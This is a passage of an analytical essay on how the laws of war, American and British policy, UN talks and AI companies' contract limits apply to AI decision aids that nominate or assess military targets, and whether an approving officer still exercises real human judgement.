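Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A machine can supply much of the estimate of harm, such as the blast radius or the number of people who usually sleep in a house. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that some armed forces already computerise their casualty estimates and that commanders use the result as one source of information.

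Software can also reveal harm that a commander might otherwise miss. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, gives the example of an electrical substation that powers military equipment but also hospitals and water pumps. A commander with a model of the grid may learn roughly how long a blackout would last and which hospitals would lose power, instead of considering its effects only in general terms. The model can still miss a great deal, because wartime data rarely include improvised repairs or informal aid routes.

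No measurement can show whether the harm to civilians is excessive, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. A decision aid can compare them only if somebody has already given the target a value. If a programmer gave every rocket launcher 50 points, a launcher that threatens a city tonight would score the same as one that has run out of rockets. The programmer would have made part of the commander's judgement months earlier, without knowing about either launcher.

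### Precautions

Article 57 contains the most detailed instructions for the people who run an attack:

1. In all military operations, take constant care to spare civilians.
2. Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and has no special protection.
3. Choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it.
4. Refrain from launching an attack that would cause excessive harm.
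5. Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
6. Warn civilians in advance of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit.
7. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

Machines can help with nearly all of this. They can compare a hundred combinations of weapon and angle, look for a playground in last week's satellite image, or find the hour when the street is emptiest. The ICRC also suggests aids that alert forces to civilians nearby or recognise protective emblems. The person's remaining task is largely to decide when enough checking has been done. That depends on what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Waiting two hours for an empty street may be feasible if the target is a warehouse but not if it is a launcher preparing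 to fire.

The school in Minab stood on a fixed site, so checking a recent picture or the school's website seems to have been feasible, regardless of how Maven performed.

### The reasonable commander and a wrong estimate

The law usually judges a commander by the standard of the "reasonable military commander". Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, explains that this means comparing the decision with what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, in good faith and with the information available at the time. Facts that investigators learn only afterwards do not count. An attack can therefore kill many civilians without being unlawful, as the Air Force inspector general concluded about the Kabul strike. But an officer who honestly believes something that no competent commander would have believed fails the test.

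Suppose a decision aid estimates that a strike on an enemy command post will kill two civilians in the hall next door. An officer approves the strike, and it kills twenty. Whether the officer acted reasonably depends first on what the officer knew about the estimate.

The figure might even have been correct. If the hall is empty nine days out of ten and holds twenty people on the tenth, the average is two people, although there are never exactly two inside. An officer who knows that the figure is an average has much more reason to find out whether anyone is in the hall today than one who takes it for a count.

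The officer should also know how old the data are, whether anyone has tested the aid in such a place, and in what conditions it tends to go wrong. None of this requires understanding the code. The ICRC recommends specific training for every user, a display that shows how current the data are and how much weight each source has, and a record, available to users, of the limits of testing. If the army provided none of this, the officer may have acted reasonably, and the fault may lie with the people who put the aid into service.

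What the law asks of the officer also depends on which checks were possible. If the command post had been there for a month and a drone was already overhead, a competent commander would have had somebody look at the hall. But if the post was about to order a rocket attack and no camera could get there in time, relying on a well-tested estimate may have been the best anyone could do.

A harder case is the officer who had only thirty seconds because five hundred other nominations were waiting. Perhaps the officer could do no more in that time, but Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, including the commanders who set the quota and could have approved fewer strikes. Lack of time should not excuse them too, because an army could then reduce its legal duties by buying software that nominates targets faster.

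Geairon argues that decision aids create no new obligations but raise the level of diligence that existing ones demand. A commander whose screen shows that a blackout would shut down three hospitals can hardly claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable. This might tempt an army to avoid software that predicts civilian harm. The duty to do everything feasible is a good argument against this, at least if the army already owns the software and has time to run it.

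### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, but this clause does not specify who must stop the attack, so it can also cover the crew carrying it out. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, similarly states that people who merely execute an attack must take appropriate steps if they learn that the target is protected.

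Jensen says the duty lasts until the attack is launched, because nobody can call back a shell. But an MQ-9 crew can sometimes divert a missile after release, so it makes more sense for the duty to last as long as somebody can still prevent the harm.

The word "apparent" matters a great deal for an aid that works close to the moment of release. Suppose software detects a child twenty seconds before release and adds one small box to a crowded screen. If nobody notices the box, the child's presence has arguably not become apparent to anyone, and the crew may not have broken this rule. The people who chose the display might still have failed to take constant care. Such a warning should interrupt the release and reach someone with the power to stop it.

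Speed also affects this duty. If an aid cuts the time between approval and release from two minutes to five seconds, the crew lose most of their chance to see a bus arrive. An army can justify that when it is defending against an incoming missile, but if the target is a parked lorry, waiting two minutes is a feasible precaution and the army gains very little by giving it up.

An aid that cues a weapon directly shares a problem with autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the legal assessments users make before activation can become out of date while the weapon is still operating. Jensen accepts that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors. Once a drone has lost its radio link, only its own software can do this. If the software cannot, the operator needs good reason to expect no relevant change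 before impact. The ICRC would prohibit an aid from feeding its recommendations straight into a weapon that attacks people without further human intervention.

### Whether the law requires a person to make the judgement

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations, and that tools may inform their judgement but not replace it. The best argument for this starts from Article 57, which places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. A duty makes sense only for someone who can understand it and answer for breaking it. Many of the article's terms also refer to the circumstances at the time, which the software's developers could not have known. On this view, an officer who attacks solely because an aid recommended it, without considering the other information reasonably available, has not assessed the attack's lawfulness.

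According to the United Nations (2019) summary of expert talks, many government delegations said that only humans can comply with humanitarian law. At least one thought that the human judgement must also be made close in time to the attack.

Dorsey worries that even when the aid is accurate and a person decides, a number can easily become an anchor, a first figure that pulls later judgements towards it. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths up to which a commander may approve a strike without asking a superior. The United States introduced such values in 2011 and had officially abandoned them by 2018. They were meant to determine who had to approve a strike, and did not define how much harm was lawful.

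Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths and an aid predicts eight. The officer approves the strike because it is below the limit. If waiting until midnight would have reduced the expected deaths to one without losing the target, the law required the officer to wait, but the estimate of eight would not prompt the officer to check. Dorsey therefore insists in her longer article on the subject, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), that attackers must exhaust precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality. She also expects commanders who repeatedly follow an aid to lose some of their ability to make that assessment themselves.

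Dorsey's account of how numbers can narrow a decision is persuasive, but numbers can also protect civilians. Without an estimate, an officer who wants to attack can assume that few people will die. An estimate lets investigators compare the expected deaths with the actual ones and ask what went wrong if, for example, eight were expected and thirty died. Showing what would lower the estimate next to the estimate, such as a smaller bomb or a later hour, could address much of Dorsey's concern.

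Jensen argues that the lawfulness of an attack depends on its results and the care taken, regardless of who or what does the analysis. He finds no requirement of human judgement in any clause of Article 57. States have not agreed on one since, and most rules of war apply in the same way to swords, bombers and robots. He also uses Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who attacks through cloud without ever seeing the target, relying on the targeting cell, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. If that is lawful, the law can hardly require a fresh human judgement from whoever releases the weapon. Jensen thinks the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law rather than the "best application humanly possible", because insisting on a person when a machine would spare more civilians would lead to more deaths.

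The US government has said similar things. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon manually, and called human control a useful means but not an end in itself. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) is more cautious than Jensen in one respect. It states that nobody has to program the machine to make legal assessments, such as whether a target is military, because there are other ways to ensure its use is lawful. That position leaves room for people to make those assessments. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguishes using autonomy to inform a commander's choice of targets from using it to select targets the commander did not know about.

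The two sides disagree less about decision aids than they appear to, because Jensen's argument is mainly about weapons that select targets themselves. An officer who approves a target decides upon the attack and must do everything feasible to verify the target, whether or not the law requires human judgement in general. An officer who approves a recommendation without reading it, despite having time to check and a video on the next screen, has broken the law under either side's interpretation. The F-16 example does not justify that approval, because a targeting cell with a lawyer had examined the pilot's target.

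Jensen and the ICRC would disagree about how much to leave to an aid that is better than people. Suppose that over a thousand strikes, an aid's casualty estimates were usually off by two, and officers who changed them made them less accurate. Jensen would have the officers leave the estimates alone. The ICRC could accept that, as long as a person decided whether the harm was excessive. Jensen would let a machine decide that too, if it could apply the rule adequately.

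It is difficult to see how anyone could show that it does. Testers can compare estimated deaths with actual deaths, but there is no agreed list of which past attacks were excessive. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a system would have to learn proportionality from precise labels, which are almost impossible to produce. Jensen treats this as a technical obstacle, not a legal one. But his standard, the best possible application, requires some way to tell which application is better. Testers can do this for counts and locations but not yet for the final weighing, so the ICRC has the stronger case on that point.

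### Legal reviews of aids

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not bind the United States, which reviews weapons under its own directives. An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether a decision aid does, especially if it is only a piece of software within a larger system, and states have not addressed the question systematically.

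The ICRC says a decision aid needs legal review in two cases: when it is built into a weapon, which makes it part of a means of warfare, and when it influences how forces use weapons, which makes it part of a method. The second case is broad, since weather forecasts and paper maps also influence how forces use weapons, and nobody sends those to a legal review. One could limit this case to aids that identify, rank or recommend a target, or estimate the harm from attacking it. An officer might use those outputs in place of a legal judgement, which is not true of a forecast.

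The ICRC wants reviewers to consider how people behave with an aid, including automation bias, and to repeat the review whenever an army uses the aid in a new way or changes what it does. A lawyer who examined only Maven's software might not have discovered that some users expected it to flag outdated records. Palantir's new functions for rechecking intelligence would presumably require another review, because officers may now rely on warnings that do not always come.

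States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results. Jensen concedes that they do not always follow the review requirement strictly.

### Criminal responsibility when the error began in software

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. To convict a person of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove what that person knew or intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the statute.

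An officer who believed an aid's false identification did not intend to attack civilians, and will usually have a defence. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction. Recklessness, meaning that the officer knew of a serious risk and went ahead, is a harder case. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The Rome Statute's general rule on intent appears stricter. The UN mission that investigated Minab relied on American knowledge of a substantial risk, so its finding of a probable war crime might be easier to sustain under customary law than under the statute.

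Commanders can be criminally liable for their own decisions, and also for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. The second kind of liability, called command responsibility, works badly when software made the mistake, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, and the officer who approved the attack may have committed no crime if they honestly believed the aid.

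Prosecutors would do better to look at the commander's own decision. Suppose a commander knows that 5% of an aid's nominations are civilians and orders staff to approve 10,000 of them without checking. The commander can expect about 500 attacks on civilians but doesn't know which ones they will be. The defence would say that every strike was aimed at a suspected fighter and that all armies make mistakes. The prosecution would reply that easy checks were available and that the commander chose a method certain to hit civilians. The prosecution's argument seems stronger if the commander had seen the error rate, but apparently no court has decided such a case.

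Developers are further from the attack. An engineer who deliberately made an aid label civilians as fighters, knowing how an army would use it, could be guilty of assisting a crime. Poor testing years before the war would almost certainly not make an engineer guilty, though the employer might face a civil claim or lose a contract. Blanchard and Bruun call the wider difficulty of assigning responsibility the "many hands" problem, because an output may reflect choices by many people at different stages. Opaque software makes this harder, since investigators may not be able to find out why the aid produced that output.

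Jensen denies that this leaves an accountability gap. He reads "those who plan or decide" to include senior commanders and even people involved in research, production and approval. The phrase plausibly covers senior commanders. At the conference that negotiated the protocol, the Swiss delegation worried that it would burden junior officers and wanted it to apply only to high command. It is much harder to read the phrase as covering engineers, since someone who trains an image classifier does not plan any particular attack. Even if all these people owed a duty of care, that would not prove that any of them had the intent a war crime requires.

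Much of the accountability for software errors may therefore have to come from outside criminal law. Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative inquiries, which can discipline individuals or change procedures without proving intent. Such inquiries could deal with an officer who skipped a check, a commander who set an impossible pace and an office that bought an untested aid. Geairon adds that any later assessment depends on tracing how people interpreted and weighed the information they had. If the system records only the time of approval and the officer's name, investigators cannot tell whether the officer ignored a warning or never received one.

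## Rules on human judgement set by governments and AI companies

The law of war applies to an attack regardless of the software used to plan it. Governments have also written rules on autonomy and AI, but most of these concern weapons, and a program that only recommends targets is usually not a weapon. How much such a rule protects human judgement depends on whether it covers the decision aid and whether it requires the approving officer to do more than press the button.

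### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, point them out and rank them, and the directive sets no minimum for the time or thought the operator gives to the selection.

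The directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further human action and explains how officials may approve them. This would make no sense if its phrase about human judgement meant that a person must control each weapon, as news reports often assume. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgement here means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in an empty valley over ten minutes could meet that standard without seeing the tank.

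For autonomous weapons, the directive mainly adds a senior review. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the head of research joining the first and the head of acquisition the second. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot meet those limits, it must stop or ask the operator. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the defence act for 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver.

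Weapons that work only in a semi-autonomous mode do not need the senior review, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A small drone that chooses which tank to attack would need approval from senior officials twice, while Maven could recommend a thousand targets in a day without that approval. A faulty drone would probably kill far fewer people than a faulty target list, so the directive is a poor guide to where review matters most.

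The 2023 version was still in force in the summer of 2026. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants the department to update its definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A better definition would help classify borderline drones, but it would not cover an aid whose user approves every strike.

### The Senate committee's text of June 2026

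In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a broader set of rules to its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the wording to a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

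The text is not hostile to military AI. It would make it American policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. Its main advance is that section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) covers some decision aids as well as lethal autonomous weapons. It applies to AI that supports any of these tasks in a lethal engagement:

- validating a target, which includes verifying its identity and status and confirming that the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack
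- deciding to engage the target
- locating, identifying and tracking a designated target
- working out the geometry, timing and limits of the attack.

The bill defines the "decision to engage" as a determination by a human official with release authority. Under this definition, software can support the decision but cannot make it.

The list does not include nominating a target. An army could argue that a system which picks a building out of a database only produces a candidate, which people then validate. In practice the two steps may overlap. The Maven users who expected it to flag outdated records may have treated a nomination as already partly validated. Congress could close this gap by adding nomination and ranking to the list.

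Another problem is that the bill exempts several categories, including autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". That phrase describes most decision aids, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that none of the duties apply to them. But Congress probably didn't intend to cover aids in one subsection and exempt nearly all of them in another, so the narrower reading seems better.

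### What the text would require of people

Every covered system would have to meet several requirements "to the maximum extent practicable". Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop the use of force at any stage, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. These three requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that builds a drone with no radio link after launch can argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. The duty would then depend on design choices that it should have constrained.

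That excuse is less useful for a decision aid, because a person is already at the screen. The remaining requirements also matter more for aids, and they lack the qualification about design. The system must give operators enough information about its status and its "decision logic" to understand and oversee it. It must also record target selection data, that logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack. Investigators could have used such records to learn much of what remains unknown about Minab, such as whether anyone opened a recent image of the site.

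The text requires commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines as the ability to exercise "informed human agency". They must be able to understand the context, intervene where the design allows, and ensure that the attack is lawful. But an officer with good training, a clear display and a working "reject" button could still approve two hundred targets in two seconds each without using these abilities, because the text sets no minimum time for each target and no limit on the number of targets per officer. The Arms Control Association points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The committee's version gives a lot of detail about the machine and rather little about what the person does with it.

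Its training rules deal most directly with what the officer does. Operators would be tested regularly on identifying targets and assessing threats without the software, so that they could still work if it failed. They would also have a way to report doubts about a system or its interface without fear of reprisal. Section 1649 would add research on whether personnel lose skills or trust their own judgement less after relying on AI. The researchers could run controlled experiments with and without the software, and follow the same people over time. If those experiments included wrong recommendations, the Pentagon could finally measure how many of them its staff catch.

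Section 1650 would require vendors to attach clear source citations to the informational text and images their AI produces. An officer reading a summary could then see that it rested on one database entry. The section does not require the citation to include a date, which might have been the most useful detail at Minab.

### Testing, review and the incident repository

The committee's text sorts weapons and AI capabilities into two levels, and those at the second level must pass the full set of tests. A weapon belongs at the second level if its failure to act as designed would pose a moderate or high risk to human life. An AI capability such as a decision aid belongs there if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure to act as designed would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the mission.

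The criteria for an aid do not include harm to civilians, although the text elsewhere gives it as a reason for having levels. An aid that recommended 999 sound targets and one school might not severely affect the mission, and might not even have failed to act as designed. Palantir has said that there is no evidence of a fault in its software at Minab, and an aid that accurately passes on a false record is working as designed.

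The review would cover more systems than the directive does but need fewer signatures. The under secretary for research and engineering, or somebody else the defense secretary chooses, would verify each system after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The policy chief would no longer have to approve. Verification would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". Three years is a long time for such software. Maven, for example, did poorly in its first test in 2020 but was central to one Army corps's targeting by 2022. It is also unclear whether a compressed copy of a language model would count as a similar variant. In the WARBENCH tests, compression sharply reduced performance.

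The text partly makes up for this by requiring the Pentagon to monitor changes in a system's surroundings, input data and use. That could catch an aid whose accuracy falls when a unit moves to a new front. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would do the testing. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office by two-thirds.

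The incident repository may be the most valuable part for decision aids. Modelled on reporting systems in civil aviation, it would collect reports of malfunctions, near misses and failures in human-machine interaction. It would include cases in which software selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. For example, if an officer noticed a playground at a site and removed the site from the target list, the repository would record the software's wrong recommendation.

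The number of such reports would help investigators distinguish a staff that catches wrong nominations from one that checks nothing. But a low number could also mean that the software was accurate or that officers did not bother to report, so investigators would still need a sample of approved targets. Classification rules would keep much of the repository secret, though the defense secretary would have to report to Congress each year until 2037 on how the department was carrying out the section.

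### Which systems the two American texts cover

The directive and the committee's text treat some familiar systems very differently.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends targets to staff | Not covered, because it is not a weapon | Covered if it supports validation or another listed task |
| Drone that homes on a vehicle the operator marked | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Exempt if the software does not choose between targets |
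| Drone that loses that vehicle and attacks a similar one | Probably autonomous, with senior review | Probably covered, but open to dispute |
| Patriot in automatic mode against incoming missiles | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Exempt |

The dispute about the third drone comes from two clauses that conflict. One exempts homing on a target that an operator "individually designated", such as a marked lorry, provided the software does not have to discriminate among potential targets. Under the other, which is part of the definition of autonomous weapons, a weapon is not autonomous solely because it homes on a "target class" that the operator designated, such as rocket launchers. A manufacturer could use the second clause to argue that a drone searching for any rocket launcher is not autonomous, even though it may attack a vehicle that no person has seen.

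The Patriot exemption covers human-supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. This is reasonable when a missile would land before anyone could approve a shot. But the exemption is based on what the weapon is meant to hit, so it can still lead to deaths when the weapon misidentifies a target. In 2003, Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing its crew.

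The duties might weaken in wartime, even for covered systems. Under a closing clause, nothing in the section prevents the rapid development and deployment of AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. Such a clause guides interpretation and does not cancel the duties outright, but a commander who wanted to skip a review during a campaign like the one against Iran would probably cite it. The clause also describes the whole section as temporary, until the technology needs less direct oversight.

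The text would ban some uses of AI regardless of review. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing targets for one, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited. It would also ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Because the level remains flexible, this ban adds little to the directive, except that only Congress could change it, while a secretary of defense can rewrite the directive.

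### The final defence bill

Negotiators from the two chambers combine a committee draft with other texts. The House had passed its own version on 22 July, and on 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated language, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators may have changed or dropped any part of the committee's section on autonomous weapons and decision aids, so the duties in that section should not be read as American law. Directive 3000.09 remains the rule for weapons until a statute replaces it, but it does not cover decision aids that are not part of a weapon.

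### British policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British government's 2022 policy paper, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. Britain therefore does not require a person to approve each target, though the government has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

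That phrase applies to weapons, while decision aids come under the same paper's general principles for military AI. One of these principles requires clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. It has the advantage of covering both weapons and ordinary software, but it is too general to set how long an officer should look at a target or how many targets a ministry may give that officer.

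The difference matters because Britain's largest plans concern the links between sensors and weapons. The government's 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network that would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Much of such a network consists of decision aids. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the British plans, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

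The criticism about records is particularly relevant to decision aids. If software predicts that a strike will kill nobody and the ministry never finds out how many people died, no one can tell whether the prediction was right. Officers may then trust the aid because they have never seen it proved wrong.

### The United Nations talks

The wording on the human role in the Geneva talks has become more flexible since the early calls for "meaningful human control". In 2019 the expert group of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on guiding principles that required humans to remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, but did not specify how much control they needed. Later drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

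The newer phrase seems designed to secure agreement. "Judgement" is the American term, supporters of a treaty wanted "control", and "context-appropriate" leaves room for both. Turkey has said that the wording does not require constant direct control. This reading is plausible because the drafts also list limits on area, duration and types of target, which an officer can set before launch. A government that wants a person to approve every target cannot rely on the phrase to require it.

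The group reached its consensus on 4 September 2026, after the late changes that Austria complained about. The group's characterisation of autonomous weapons excludes a decision aid with an "accept" button, because an operator steps in before the attack. If a future instrument kept that scope, an army could exempt a system from the rules by adding one person to press the button, even if that person accepted everything the software proposed. Blanchard and Bruun's "de facto" autonomous weapons would be exempt in this way.

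Jurist reports that in November the 128 states that belong to the convention gave the group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They left open whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and will return to that question when the draft is finished.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's legal argument is partly right, since the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply. But these duties do not specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's software, or when a search area is too large for the commander to exercise meaningful judgement.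 A legal instrument could add this kind of detail.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a large majority. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

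Both assessments are defensible. Governments had talked for more than ten years without agreeing to draft an instrument, and now they have a deadline. But the same states can block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but some of the countries that build the most advanced weapons would not join.

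### Ways to cover decision aids internationally

States could bring decision aids under international rules in at least three ways. They could widen the talks on autonomous weapons, negotiate separate rules for aids, or include aids in broader agreements on military AI.

Widening the current talks would close the gap created by the "accept" button, but it could also derail them. The experts needed years to characterise autonomous weapons, and a definition that includes maps, translation software and casualty estimates would reopen the argument. The group might manage to extend the talks only to aids that send recommendations directly to fire control. These are already close to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's proposed ban on aids used this way against people could be a starting point.

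Separate rules could deal with what makes an aid dangerous, such as the pace of nominations, the age of the data and the pressure to agree. They might require armies to record refusals or to test staff with known false targets. The drafters would still have to distinguish software that recommends a target from software that only informs people, and governments would have to reveal something about how they choose targets, which few seem eager to do.

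The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. This is more relevant to an officer at a targeting screen than much of the discussion in Geneva. But the declaration is not binding, and nobody checks whether the training works.

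### The limits that AI companies set

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can also restrict its use through their contracts. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, and the disagreement became public in early 2026.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. But he supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not plan to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

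At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Neither preliminary ruling settled whether a supplier may keep such limits in a military contract.

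The Pentagon has a good point about accountability. Voters can remove a government that wages war badly, but they can't remove the head of an AI company. A commander also needs to know in advance that a system will work during an operation. Anthropic's case is stronger on reliability, because a developer usually knows more than its customer about how a model fails. Refusing to sell a product for a use the seller considers unsafe is also different from directing a military operation.

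Neither of Anthropic's limits covers decision aids. Claude was in use with Maven when the war with Iran began, and an officer who reads Claude's summary of a target file before approving a strike is not using a fully autonomous weapon. Even if Anthropic won completely, its models could still influence which targets people approve. The limit on fully autonomous weapons would also not help if those people approved every target.

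OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. The wording it published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition weakens the limit, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but not a human in the loop. The Pentagon could therefore approve an autonomous weapon under its own policy and argue that the contract allowed it.

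OpenAI also cited a technical limit, saying it would provide its models only through the cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so this restriction may do more than the contract's wording to keep OpenAI's models out of such weapons. It does not restrict an aid at a headquarters with a good connection, where staff draw up target lists.

Companies can also drop their limits quickly. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, and dropped the promise in February 2025. A supplier that keeps a limit may lose the contract to one that does not. Terms of use could still help with decision aids if they covered the approval itself, for example by requiring an army to log how long officers spend on each target and how many targets they refuse. A company would need at least a summary of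 those logs to enforce such a term, but armed forces have so far kept these figures secret even from their own public.

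## Moral arguments over whether an aid displaces the person who decides

Governments and companies can require a person to approve every strike, but no rule can settle whether the strike is then that person's own decision, or how much that matters if using an aid would spare civilians. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have argued about both questions, mostly in relation to autonomous weapons, and some of their arguments change when a person still has to approve the strike.

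### The argument from final approval

Armed forces usually defend decision aids with some version of this argument:

1. The weapon cannot fire until a person approves the attack.
2. That person can refuse any recommendation.
3. Someone who could have refused an attack but approved it has decided to attack.
4. Therefore the person decides, whatever the aid did beforehand.

The argument is right that, unlike with an autonomous weapon, nobody dies if the officer does nothing. It is also right that taking advice doesn't in itself mean giving up a decision, since a minister who follows a civil servant's recommendation has still decided.

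Critics doubt that being able to refuse is enough, because the aid has already selected what the officer sees. If a district contains 400 possible targets and the aid displays ten, the officer can refuse all ten but cannot choose any of the other 390. The screen may also offer only "accept" and "reject" when the sensible choice would be to watch the building for another hour.

A defender can reply that people always choose from a limited set of options. Diners who order from a menu decide what to eat, even though the cook decided what to offer. The reply is fair for the list of targets, at least if all ten are lawful. Someone in the third building has little reason to complain that the officer never saw the eleventh building, unless attacking the eleventh would have served the same purpose with less harm.

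The reply that the officer can still refuse is much weaker when the aid selects the evidence. If the aid displays a photograph of a lorry outside an arms depot but leaves out the next one, in which a family is unloading furniture from the same lorry, the officer is free to refuse but has no reason to. The power to refuse protects the family only if the officer can see the second photograph. An officer could refuse one recommendation in ten at random, but this would stop about 10% of the right strikes as well as 10% of the wrong ones, so it would demonstrate the power to refuse without adding any judgement.

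Final approval can therefore be a real decision if the officer has the means and time to examine the material behind the aid's selection, for example by opening the original video. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and should define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement. For a decision aid, that definition would also cover the choice of what the screen shows.

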